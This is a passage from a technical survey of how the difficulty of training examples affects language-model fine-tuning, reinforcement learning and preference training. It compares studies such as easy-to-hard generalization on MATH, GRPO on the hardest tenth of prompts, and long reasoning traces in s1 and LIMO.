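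| AdvancedIF, overall | 28.2 | 36.6 | 8.4 |
| AdvancedIF, single-turn prompts | 34.1 | 40.1 | 6.0 |
| MultiChallenge, overall | 41.1 | 51.2 | 10.1 |
| MultiChallenge, retaining earlier instructions | 23.6 | 45.7 | 22.1 |

Every training prompt was a single request, yet the largest gain was in remembering instructions from earlier in a conversation. Mehta and colleagues suggest that tracking 19 requirements in one prompt takes the same skill as tracking requirements that arrive over several turns. If so, the model learned something more general from dense prompts than how to meet the individual constraints.

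They leave a controlled test of this explanation to future work. All the results come from one training run, so it is unclear how much the gains would vary across runs. They also did not test 900 prompts with only a few criteria each, which might have produced the same transfer. The company that reports the gains also made the dataset.

Peng and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation, although its result bears more directly on prompts with few constraints. They removed every training prompt with fewer than two constraints, and the Tülu model's IFEval score still rose from 68.4% to 84.5%. Training on many constraints clearly can help with few, but it is still unknown whether it helps more than an equal amount of training on few.

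### Difficulty or extra practice

A prompt with five constraints is harder than a prompt with one, but it also gives the model more constraints to practise. In He and colleagues' comparison, the two groups had equal numbers of examples, so the combined group contained roughly three times as many constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues' runs with a higher maximum number of constraints per prompt also gave the model more practice. In both experiments, the extra practice alone could explain the gains, even if difficulty had no benefit of its own.

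Three training sets would separate the explanations. The percentages below are the base model's success rates before training, assuming that failures are independent.

| Training set | Prompts | Constraints per prompt | Success on each constraint | Success on whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, single | 10,000 | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Easy, combined | 2,000 | 5 | 90% | 59% |
| Hard, single | 2,000 | 1 | 59% | 59% |

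The first two sets both contain 10,000 constraints, so if the combined set produced a better model on new single-constraint prompts, the number of constraints in training could not be the reason. The single-constraint set would even have an advantage, with five times as many prompts and far more response text.

The last two sets have the same number of prompts and the same difficulty. Hard single constraints could be stricter versions of the easy ones, such as exactly 50 words instead of fewer than 50. If the two sets worked equally well, difficulty would be enough to explain the results. If the combined set worked better, the benefit would come from putting several constraints in one prompt, either because they provide more practice or because the model learns to track them together. Comparing the first two sets would help decide which.

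For supervised fine-tuning, every response would have to meet all its constraints, or the harder sets would also contain more errors. The researcher should test the models on types of constraint absent from all the sets, and measure the quality of the answers separately. A fourth set could use constraints that interact, like those in the restaurant schedule. Practice with single constraints is least likely to be enough for these, because a model that handles each constraint well on its own may still fail to meet them all together.

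## Whether training on hard questions helps with easy ones, and the reverse

Questions with checkable answers allow a more direct test of what a model learns from hard and easy examples. A researcher splits a dataset into groups by difficulty, fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each group, and tests every copy on questions from all the groups. If a model learns more from hard examples, the copy trained on them should do best on hard questions and no worse than the other copies on easy ones.

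Researchers who study human oversight of AI are more interested in the opposite direction, from easy training questions to hard test questions. People can label easy questions much more reliably than hard ones. Human experts get about 90% of MMLU's questions right but at most 72% of GPQA's, so their labels for a set like GPQA would contain many errors. If training on easy questions also improved a model's answers to hard ones, it would ease the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to supervise a model on tasks that people struggle to judge.

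### Easy examples and hard tests

Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They used school science questions (ARC), high-school and college questions (MMLU), trivia questions that combine several facts (StrategyQA), and math word problems (GSM8K). In GSM8K, for example, they counted problems with two or three steps as easy and those with six to eleven as hard. Their main model was the base model Llama 2 70B. They gave it eight to ten examples in the prompt, lightly fine-tuned it on 160 examples, or used 160 examples to train a simple classifier on its internal states.

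They measured accuracy on hard questions only and calculated how much of the benefit of hard training data the easy data provided:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{accuracy after easy data} - \text{accuracy with no data}}{\text{accuracy after hard data} - \text{accuracy with no data}}.$$

If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones, the easy examples recover 8 of the 10 points gained from hard examples, or 80% of the gap.

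With examples in the prompt, easy data recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap for all six human measures of difficulty. On ARC and MMLU, easy and hard examples worked equally well. Light fine-tuning gave similar results except on GSM8K, where training on easy problems was worse for hard problems but just as good over the full range. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science and mathematics questions, training on eighth-grade science questions recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade questions recovered 57%.

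Hase and colleagues think that a few easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, an explanation similar to the superficial alignment hypothesis. Accuracy also depended on how difficult the examples were, so they did more than show the answer format. But 160 examples are probably too few to teach a new skill, so these results are weak evidence about larger training sets, where Liu and colleagues found that harder data became more useful. Some of the test questions may also have appeared in the model's pretraining data.

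The experiment is also relevant to dataset size, because hard questions cost more to write and label. Hase and colleagues trained classifiers on 10 to 320 examples and assumed that a hard example costs twice as much as an easy one. For the same money, the larger easy set gave better accuracy on hard questions more often than not. Easy data also did better on MMLU when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

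### Both directions in competition mathematics

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used the MATH dataset, which grades competition problems from level 1 to level 5. They called levels 1 to 3 easy and levels 4 and 5 hard, which split the problems roughly in half. They fine-tuned Llemma 7B, a base model for mathematics, on the easy half, the hard half or both. They ran this comparison twice, once with worked solutions from an early version of GPT-4 and once with better ones from ChatGPT. The table gives accuracy on 500 test problems.

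| Training problems | GPT-4 solutions, hard tests (%) | GPT-4 solutions, all tests (%) | ChatGPT solutions, hard tests (%) | ChatGPT solutions, all tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1–3 | 12.2 | 19.8 | 14.9 | 30.0 |
| Levels 4–5 | 13.0 | 18.4 | 15.3 | 30.4 |
| All levels | 9.9 | 20.6 | 13.7 | 31.4 |

Training on all difficulty levels gave the best overall accuracy, and training on hard problems alone gave the best accuracy on hard ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that models have trouble generalizing both from easy problems to hard ones and from hard to easy. But the differences are very small. The test has about 260 hard problems, and training on hard problems instead of easy ones produced only one or two more correct answers on them. This small gap agrees with the finding that easy data are nearly as good as hard data for hard tests.

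Training on the combined set gave an overall advantage of one to two points, but it also had about twice as many problems as either half. A combined set the same size as each half would have shown whether the advantage came from mixing difficulties or just from the extra data.

Training only on easy problems fell further behind training on all levels when the model was larger and the solutions were better. With ChatGPT's solutions, Llemma 34B scored 35.4% overall after training on all levels and 32.2% after training on the easy half. With the weaker GPT-4 solutions, the difference was less than a point. Sun and colleagues suggest that weaker solutions may teach only the format of the task, which easy problems can teach as well as hard ones.

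### Ten levels of difficulty

Dividing questions into only easy and hard groups can hide a lot of variation in difficulty, so Kordi and colleagues used their estimates from item response theory to divide each of six datasets into ten equal groups. They then fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested each resulting model on the other nine.

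Models improved most on questions close in difficulty to the ones they were trained on. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained on the easiest tenth improved on other easy questions but did much worse from about the middle of the range upward. On BBH, models trained on the hardest groups became less accurate on easy questions than they had been before fine-tuning. GSM8K was a partial exception, with moderate transfer for the Qwen models but almost none for the Llama models. On ARC, fine-tuning hardly changed accuracy at any level.

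Kordi and colleagues conclude that neither easy nor hard data alone improves a model across the whole range of difficulty. Faulty labels do not seem to explain this, since the team found only five wrong answers in the hardest tenth of GSM8K, less than 4% of that group.

Damage from fine-tuning may explain some of the fall in accuracy on questions far from the training questions in difficulty. The models had already been through instruction tuning, and most groups were small, with about 117 questions per group in ARC and 76 in MuSR, a set of long stories with questions. Five passes over so few examples can make a capable model worse at questions unlike them. On MATH, training on the dataset's own answers or solutions lowered every model's accuracy, and Kordi and colleagues had to replace many of the solutions with correct ones sampled from Qwen and Llama models. A fall in accuracy can therefore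 come from training responses that fit the model poorly as well as from the difference in difficulty.

### Changing the difficulty or the form

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) compared changing a problem's difficulty with changing how it is presented. Their task was to find the shortest time needed to finish a set of steps, given how long each step takes and which steps must wait for others. The same problem can appear as an everyday description, as a graph or as a piece of code. They defined a problem's complexity as the number of steps plus the number of dependencies between them.

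Training Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on the 802 problems with a complexity of 14 or less also improved accuracy on more complex problems under three of the four training methods. The exception was supervised fine-tuning on final answers without any working. Reinforcement learning transferred best. But training on graphs or code brought little or no improvement on everyday descriptions of the same underlying problems, and sometimes made the model worse.

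These models did better on a harder problem in a familiar form than on an equivalent problem in a new form. When an experiment's easy and hard questions come from different sources, poor transfer between them may therefore have little to do with difficulty.

### Why the results differ

The four studies used different models and measured transfer in different ways.

| Study | Measure of difficulty | Models | Training examples | Main comparison |
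|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Mostly human, such as school grade or number of steps | Base, up to 72 billion parameters | About 10 in the prompt, or 160 | Training on hard questions |
| Sun and colleagues | Level assigned to each competition problem | Base, 7 and 34 billion | Thousands of problems with solutions | Training on all levels |
| Kordi and colleagues | Answers from thousands of models | Instruction-tuned, 1 to 14 billion | About 76 to 1,200 per group | The model before fine-tuning |
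| Lin and colleagues | Steps plus dependencies | Instruction-tuned, 1.5 to 7 billion | 802 | The model before fine-tuning |

The same result can look like a success or a failure depending on the comparison. Suppose a model solves 70% of the hard questions before fine-tuning, 72% after training on hard data, and 71.6% after training on easy data. Transfer looks strong if the easy data are compared with the hard data, because they produce 80% of the improvement. It looks weak if the fine-tuned model is compared with the original, because accuracy rises by only 1.6 points.

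Kordi and colleagues give more weight to how difficulty is measured. Difficulty for people and for models often differs, so groups that people label "easy" and "hard" can overlap a great deal in how often models fail. Transfer between such groups should be easy. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also found strong transfer with a measure based on models' losses.

The size of the difficulty gap between training and test questions probably matters as well, and the two studies agree on this point. Hase and colleagues saw transfer weaken between third grade and college, and the later study's ten groups include pairs much further apart in difficulty than the average easy and hard questions.

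The training method also affects transfer. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, training on the same easy problems helped with hard ones when the model learned from worked reasoning, but not when it learned from answers alone. Many of the questions in Kordi and colleagues' study have one-letter or one-word answers, which may have limited what the model could carry over to harder questions.

None of these experiments supports training only on hard questions when the model will face questions of all difficulties. Supervised fine-tuning on hard questions gave slightly better results on hard tests than fine-tuning on easy ones, but not always.

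### Learning from rewards

As with the constraint prompts, a model in reinforcement learning learns nothing from a question when all its responses get the same reward. How often this happens depends on the question's difficulty. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the rewards of a group of responses to the same prompt. If response i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its advantage is

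$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r},$$

where r̄ is the average reward in the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one response out of eight is correct, it gets an advantage of 0.875 and the others get −0.125. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are right, every advantage is zero.

For a prompt with success rate p, the chance that eight independent attempts include both a success and a failure is

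$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

| Success rate | Chance of both outcomes in eight attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% |
| 0.10 | 57% |
| 0.50 | 99% |
| 0.90 | 57% |
| 0.99 | 8% |

Very hard and very easy prompts are therefore equally likely to be wasted. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a project with 919 hard training tasks, where the model learned mainly from tasks it solved on some attempts but not others. The useful dataset was therefore smaller than 919 tasks, and it changed during training as the model's success rates changed.

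### Training on the hardest tenth

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, compared hard and easy prompts under GRPO. They estimated each model's success rate on every training question from five or ten attempts, then trained for the same number of steps on the easiest tenth, the hardest tenth, a tenth from the middle or a random tenth. The two tasks were GSM8K and tracking seven objects through a series of swaps. The table gives the improvement in test accuracy, in percentage points.

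| Task and model | Easiest | Middle | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |
| Swaps, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | −1.6 | 13.6 |
| Swaps, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| Swaps, Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 32.8 |

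The hardest tenth worked best in every case. Pikus and colleagues explain this by the share of training steps in which the model's attempts had mixed results. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the share was 34% with the hardest questions and less than 4% with the easiest. The model soon answers an easy question correctly nearly every time, and the question stops contributing, while a hard one keeps producing mixed results as the model improves. Llama 3.1 8B started with a much lower score on GSM8K, so even its easiest questions gave mixed results in 21% of steps, and the advantage of the hardest tenth over the easiest fell to about four points.

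Much of the headline gap arose because the easy questions were poor training data. Training on the hardest tenth of questions raised GSM8K scores by only one to five points over training on a random tenth. The advantage was larger for the two Qwen models on the swapping task, but each training set for that task had only about 12 questions.

The GSM8K gains are also suspiciously large. A model that improves by 39 points must have started at 61% or lower, yet in Wang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5 7B, an older and smaller model than Qwen3-14B, solved 87% of GSM8K after ordinary fine-tuning. Part of the improvement may have come from learning to finish responses and present answers in the expected form.

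Pikus and colleagues also report that only training on the hardest questions improved Qwen3-4B's score on the 2025 AIME, from 33.3% to 40.0%. That test had 15 questions and the model got eight attempts at each, so it solved one more question than before.

Later experiments found similar results in other tasks. In *Chart-RL* (2026), which tests question answering on charts, a model trained on easy tasks quickly leveled off at about 90% accuracy on them, and its scores on two outside tests fell by about 1%. Training on hard tasks raised the test scores, and accuracy on those tasks rose throughout training from about 20%. *DRIVE* (2025) reports that a larger share of hard problems in the training data improved results on every test of competitive programming. It also reports that training on a single hard problem could improve performance on other hard problems but barely changed performance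 on easy ones. This resembles what Kordi and colleagues found in supervised fine-tuning, where transfer was mostly between questions of similar difficulty.

### When hard prompts are too hard

Sun and colleagues got the opposite result with reinforcement learning on MATH. They started from a Llemma 7B model fine-tuned on easy problems with the GPT-4 solutions, then trained it with PPO, an older method that still needs some responses to succeed even though it does not compare responses within a group.

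| Problems used for reinforcement learning | Source of reward | Easy tests (%) | Hard tests (%) | All tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| Easy | Correct answers | 42.0 | 14.1 | 27.4 |
| Hard | Correct answers | 34.0 | 9.2 | 21.0 |
| All | Correct answers | 42.0 | 10.7 | 25.6 |
| All | Answers to easy problems, plus a reward model | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |

Training on hard problems raised overall accuracy by about one point, while training on easy ones raised it by almost eight. This result probably differs from that of Pikus and colleagues because the hard problems here were harder for the model. It solved only about 12% of the hard test problems before reinforcement learning, so it probably failed nearly every attempt on many of the hard training problems. The models that Pikus and colleagues trained could still sometimes solve GSM8K's hardest problems.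 Both results fit the calculation for eight attempts, which favors prompts that the model sometimes solves, whatever their difficulty label.

If prompts are too hard for the model, a developer can make them easier or save them until the model improves. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites hard problems in easier forms and raises the difficulty as the model improves. Other methods add hints or the beginning of a solution. *RLVE* (2025) generates new problems during training, starting with the simplest and adding the next difficulty level whenever the model's accuracy at the current highest level passes a threshold. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes filters that instead discard prompts the model always solves or always fails.

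Such filters need a reliable estimate of the success rate, which is the subject of *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026). A few failures are weak evidence that a model cannot learn from a prompt. A model with a true success rate of 10% on a prompt will fail all of its first eight attempts 43% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, going from eight attempts to 64 raises the chance of at least one success from 8% to 47%. The extra attempts make hard prompts more useful, but they use computing time that could have gone to other prompts.

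### Grading hard answers with a model trained on easy ones

The last row of the table comes from Sun and colleagues' main proposal for human oversight. They reasoned that judging a solution is easier than writing one, so a judge trained on easy problems might still be useful on hard ones. They trained reward models on solutions to level 1 to 3 problems, with each step labeled as correct or incorrect, then used the models to score solutions at all levels.

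The reward model's scores can be used to weight votes among sampled solutions. For a problem about a robot moving down a hallway, 139 of the sampled solutions gave the wrong answer, 36 meters, and 99 gave the right one, 10 meters. A majority vote would have produced 36 meters. But the reward model gave most of the wrong solutions low scores, which totaled 11.3, compared with 23.7 for the right ones, so the weighted vote came out as 10 meters. With 1,024 solutions per problem, weighted voting raised Llemma 34B's accuracy from 24.8% for a single response to 52.5%. Its advantage over majority voting was largest on hard problems.

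The reward model also helped in reinforcement learning. Training on all the problems gave 29.4% when the reward model scored the steps and only the easy problems had known answers, compared with 25.6% when the reward came from correct answers to every problem. A reward for good steps can distinguish between two failed attempts, so the model can learn from a hard problem before solving it.

This does not show that the hard problems themselves were useful, because Sun and colleagues do not report a PPO run that used the reward model on easy problems alone. When they made that comparison with another training method and the ChatGPT solutions, adding hard problems lowered accuracy from 34.0% to 29.2%. The evidence that a judge can generalize from easy to hard problems is stronger than the evidence that hard problems then make better training data.

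### Difficult preference pairs

Another kind of training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. For a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, it computes the margin

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right],$$

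where π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under the model before DPO, and β sets the scale. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). It is about 0.13 when m is 2, 0.69 when m is 0, and 2.13 when m is −2, which means that the model has moved toward the rejected response.

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) used this loss to measure difficulty. They trained models on half of the pairs and computed the loss on the other half, repeating this with different splits. The pairs with a high loss were also the ones that models learned late in training.

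They then trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two preference datasets. Training on only the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs gave better results than training on all of them. On the larger dataset, including the difficult pairs lowered win rates by 9.4% overall. Even with the pairs ordered from easy to hard, performance fell once training reached the difficult ones.

Gao and colleagues think these pairs exceed the model's capacity, citing their finding that the best share of a dataset to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. To test whether the difficult pairs were simply mislabeled, they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the hardest 40%, which did not help. This rules out nearly all of those labels being wrong, but some still could be, since swapping would then correct some labels and spoil others. Performance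 fell further on the dataset known to contain mislabeled pairs, so errors may account for part of the harm.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) ranks pairs of responses by the margin a preference-trained model gives between them, and keeps the pairs with the smallest margins because they should be the most informative for training. A small margin can mean that the two responses differ in a subtle but important way, or that they are about equally good and the label is close to arbitrary. A method that keeps such pairs therefore needs more reliable labels than one that discards them.

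In these experiments, difficulty depends more on the pair of responses than on the prompt. A simple request for a birthday message produces a difficult pair if both messages are good, and a hard mathematics problem produces an easy pair if one solution is obviously wrong. Removing difficult pairs can therefore improve a model without making the training prompts easier.

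## How much the depth of reasoning in the response matters

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss usually counts only the response, so what a model learns from a hard prompt depends on what the response contains. For example, a prompt might ask for the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5. If the response is just "1", it doesn't include the method. A fuller response would include the steps: 7, 7², 7³ and 7⁴ leave remainders of 2, 4, 3 and 1, the pattern then repeats, and 100 is a multiple of 4, so the remainder is 1. The prompt is equally hard in both cases, but only the fuller response contains a method that works on other problems.

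*Orca* (Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues, 2023), from Microsoft, was an early attempt to train on explanations instead of answers alone. Its developers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to explain their answers step by step, then fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the results. Orca did better on reasoning tests than the Vicuna model of the same size, which was trained on ordinary conversations. But Orca was also trained on millions of examples, far more than Vicuna, so the explanations were not the only difference.

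Later teacher models, such as DeepSeek-R1, write reasoning traces thousands of tokens long, with checks, abandoned attempts and fresh starts. These traces are longer than explanations, but not necessarily deeper if depth is the number of reasoning steps, as Jung and Jung define it. Most experiments vary length and depth together.

### Hard prompts with and without the reasoning

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested what a model learns from hard prompts when the responses omit the reasoning trace. They collected 4,618 correct responses to hard mathematics problems from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. Each response had a long reasoning trace followed by a worked solution. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the full responses and another on the responses with the trace removed.

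On four mathematics tests, the untrained model averaged 54.2% (the paper prints 56.7%, but its four scores average to the lower figure). Training on full responses raised the average to 66.3%, while training on the worked solutions alone lowered it to 49.5%. Both training sets used the same prompts, so the prompts' difficulty didn't help here without the thinking part. Some of the drop could come from the unusual format, since the model had presumably learned to leave its thinking section empty.

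Short responses did less badly in the *NaturalThoughts* experiments. Li, Emad and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either on DeepSeek-R1's full responses or only on the condensed answers that followed its thinking. They also tried mixtures, including one that kept full traces only for hard questions, with difficulty again judged by disagreement between models. Before this training, the model scored 29.0% on GPQA.

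| Responses used in training | Share with full traces | GPQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Condensed answers only | 0% | 34.0 |
| Random mixture | 40% | 36.7 |
| Random mixture | 60% | 37.5 |
| Full traces for hard questions only | 36% | 38.9 |
| Full traces throughout | 100% | 37.6 |

Condensed answers alone produced more than half of the improvement. The comparison between the 36% and 40% mixtures is more informative because the two training sets had similar numbers of traces. Putting the traces on hard questions instead of random ones added 2.2 points. This difference is only about four of GPQA's 198 questions, but it suggests that a deep response helps more on a hard prompt than on an easy one.

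### The thousand questions of s1

Two small datasets from early 2025 did much to popularize fine-tuning on hard questions with long reasoning traces. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a trace and solution for each. They removed badly formatted examples, then every question that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. To choose the final 1,000, they repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew a question from it, favoring questions with longer traces. The final set covered 50 subjects.

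They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set, on other selections of 1,000 examples, and on the whole pool. The table gives accuracy on the 2024 AIME and two larger tests.

| Training set | AIME 2024 (%) | Math500 (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Random 1,000 | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| Evenly spread over subjects, 1,000 | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| s1 selection, 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
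| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Another model, trained on the 1,000 longest traces, scored 90.4% on Math500 and 59.6% on GPQA. On AIME, the interval for its estimated difference from the s1 model ran from 37 points worse to no difference. The interval is this wide because the test has only 30 problems. The s1 model solved 15 of them, and the model trained on random questions solved 11.

Random questions with long traces gave 6.6 of the 9 points gained on Math500. Careful selection mattered more on AIME and GPQA, but it combined difficulty, variety and quality, and none of the comparison sets removed only the difficulty filter. The selected set did not beat the full pool, but training on it took 7 GPU-hours instead of 394.

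The advantage over random choice did not appear in another experiment. Li, Emad and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 44.9% on their four tests after training on the s1 questions, and 44.7% after training on 1,000 random questions from their own pool. As with LIMO, the wider range of subjects in that pool may have raised the score for the random questions.

### LIMO's two comparisons

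In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of mathematics problems. They removed those that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved within a few attempts, then kept only the 817 on which much stronger reasoning models often failed. For each problem, they gathered solutions from people and models and chose the ones with the clearest organization, the fullest explanation of difficult steps and the most checking. Training on these problems and solutions raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on the 2024 AIME from 16.5% to 57.1%.

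Two further experiments tested the effects of responses and prompts separately. In the first, Ye and colleagues kept the same 500 problems and sorted their solutions into five grades, from bare lists of steps to thorough, self-checking explanations. Training on the best solutions rather than the worst raised scores by about 15 points on AIME and 12 points on Math500. In the second, DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions to three sets of 500 problems, drawn from the two easiest levels of the MATH dataset, its harder levels, and past AIME papers. The model trained on the hardest set scored 51.5% on the 2024 AIME, a gain of 16 points from changing only the problems.

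By these figures, the choice of prompts and the quality of responses mattered about equally. But the model trained on the easiest problems must have scored about 35%, roughly double its score before training, so it learned a great deal from long traces on easy problems. The hardest set also had advantages besides difficulty, since it drew on earlier editions of the test and harder problems tend to get longer traces. In the experiment with five grades, the better solutions came from different authors and led the model to write longer responses.

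Ye and colleagues also report that 817 examples beat much larger sets. On Math500, their model, LIMO, scored 94.8%, against 80.6% for a model trained on 114,000 examples from OpenThoughts. But *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 90.6% for OpenThinker-32B, also trained on 114,000 examples. It also reports 72.6% on AIME for a model trained on 800,000 examples, well above LIMO's 57.1%. Small differences between papers are hard to trust, since even the Qwen model before fine-tuning scored 16.5% on AIME in the LIMO paper and 26.7% in the s1 paper.

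A small set also works only if the base model has had the right pretraining. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of equal size, scored only 10.0% on AIME after fine-tuning on the same LIMO examples. Ye and colleagues take this as support for their view that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has.

### Trace length against problem difficulty

Shen and colleagues argue that hard problems help mainly because their reasoning traces are long. To test this, they built pairs of training sets that differed in difficulty but had similar trace lengths and the same number of examples.

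In the first pair, a model wrote new problems from lists of four mathematical ideas. One set had problems with several supposedly simple parts, and the other had single complex problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 13.3% on the 2024 AIME after training on the multi-part set and 10.0% after training on the complex set, a difference of one problem. In the second pair, one set had long examples that each joined two unrelated problems, such as how quickly 48 blacksmiths can shoe 60 horses and how many hot dogs are left after packing. The other set had single hard problems, such as finding the angle at which a falling ladder starts to slip. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 33.3% after training on either set.

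These results suggest that difficulty adds little once traces are equally long, but the first pair is a poor comparison because its multi-part problems may not have been easy. The instructions for writing them specified a solution path that is not obvious, hidden constraints and a point where solvers must "pause and think deeply". The second pair is a better comparison, but a 30-problem test could miss a real difference.

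Shen and colleagues then varied trace length, training the 32-billion-parameter model on sets of 300 problems of the same stated difficulty, with traces of 1,500, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 tokens. Accuracy rose from 87.6% to nearly 93% on Math500, about 1.8 points per doubling of trace length, and from 56.9% to over 63% on GPQA. But the set with the longest traces also contained eight times as much text as the shortest, about 3.6 million tokens instead of 450,000. A set of 2,400 short examples would have shown whether the gain came from longer traces or from more training text.

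Training on longer traces also made the model write more during the test. Its correct responses averaged 4,716 tokens after training on the longest traces and 2,148 after training on the shortest. It may have scored higher because it used more computation on each problem, rather than because it learned to reason better at a given length.

Shen and colleagues' final dataset, Long1K, consists mostly of pairs of problems joined together. The model trained on it beat LIMO on Math500 (95.6% against 94.8%) and GPQA (71.1% against 66.7%). On the 2024 AIME it scored 50.7%, below LIMO and well below the 64.7% of an updated s1 model. Joining easier problems may therefore be a low-effort substitute for hard ones on many tests, but perhaps not on the hardest.

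### Choosing questions by difficulty or response length

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran a larger-scale comparison of ways to choose questions. For each test, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and evaluated it on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. One method had GPT-4o mini rate each question's difficulty and kept the hardest. Another had a model answer each question directly and kept the questions with the longest answers. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote the reasoning traces used for training.

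Selecting questions by difficulty rating worked best for code, where it beat random selection by 6 points on average. Selecting by response length worked best for mathematics, with a gain of 4 points, and for science. This is some of the better evidence for hard prompts, because the number of examples and the teacher were held fixed, and the selection did not use the training responses. Harder questions probably still got longer traces, so the experiment does not separate difficulty from length. The ratings may also reflect something other than difficulty, since GPT-4o labeled the LeetCode problems badly.

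Li, Emad and colleagues looked at whether length could explain their selection results. They had a model label the strategies in each trace, such as checking an answer or backtracking, and favored traces with five to eight different strategies. The selected traces had almost the same lengths as random ones, but average accuracy was higher by 0.9 points with 10,000 examples and 1.4 points with 500,000, so length cannot account for this small gain. The least wordy traces, however, gave an average accuracy of 44.4%, compared with 46.4% for traces of medium wordiness and 45.9% for the wordiest.

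### Wrong answers and broken structure

The traces in these datasets contain many mistakes. Muennighoff and colleagues graded only 53.6% of the s1 solutions as correct, but they kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. Guha and colleagues found no benefit from removing bad answers. A model trained on answers that GPT had verified scored 61.4% on mathematics, compared with 64.8% for one trained on a random selection of the same size.

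Li, Cao and colleagues tested which parts of their reasoning traces mattered by corrupting either the content of the steps or the way the steps fit together.

| Training traces | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct and unchanged | 66.3 |
| All with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
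| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 |
| All steps affected by insertions | 44.5 |

Training on examples with wrong answers or nonsense arithmetic lowered accuracy by 3 or 4 points, while shuffling the reasoning steps removed most of the gain from training. Replacing every digit, however, reduced accuracy to 2.7%. Length and vocabulary alone did not improve accuracy either: with two-thirds of the steps deleted, the trained model wrote nine times as much as the original model and used far more words like "wait", but it was no more accurate.

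The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* describes a more extreme case, in which as few as ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning scores. Ten examples can hardly teach mathematics, so they probably taught the model to work at length before answering. This resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis, except that the model learns a way of working rather than a conversational style. It also weakens the case for hard prompts, because the model evidently didn't need correct solutions to hard problems to learn this. But a larger dataset may teach more, as the same survey cites evidence that fine-tuning can increase the number of problems a model can solve.

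*Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) separates the effect of structure from that of token count more carefully. Its structured traces include summaries of intermediate outcomes, which a control replaces with meaningless mask tokens to keep sequence length and training computation the same. Both versions beat ordinary fine-tuning, but the real summaries helped more, with an average gain of 3.66 points. Extra tokens therefore helped even when they carried no information, but they did not explain the whole gain.

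### When longer traces help less

*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* reports that accuracy first rises with the length of the reasoning trace and then falls. The best length is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models.

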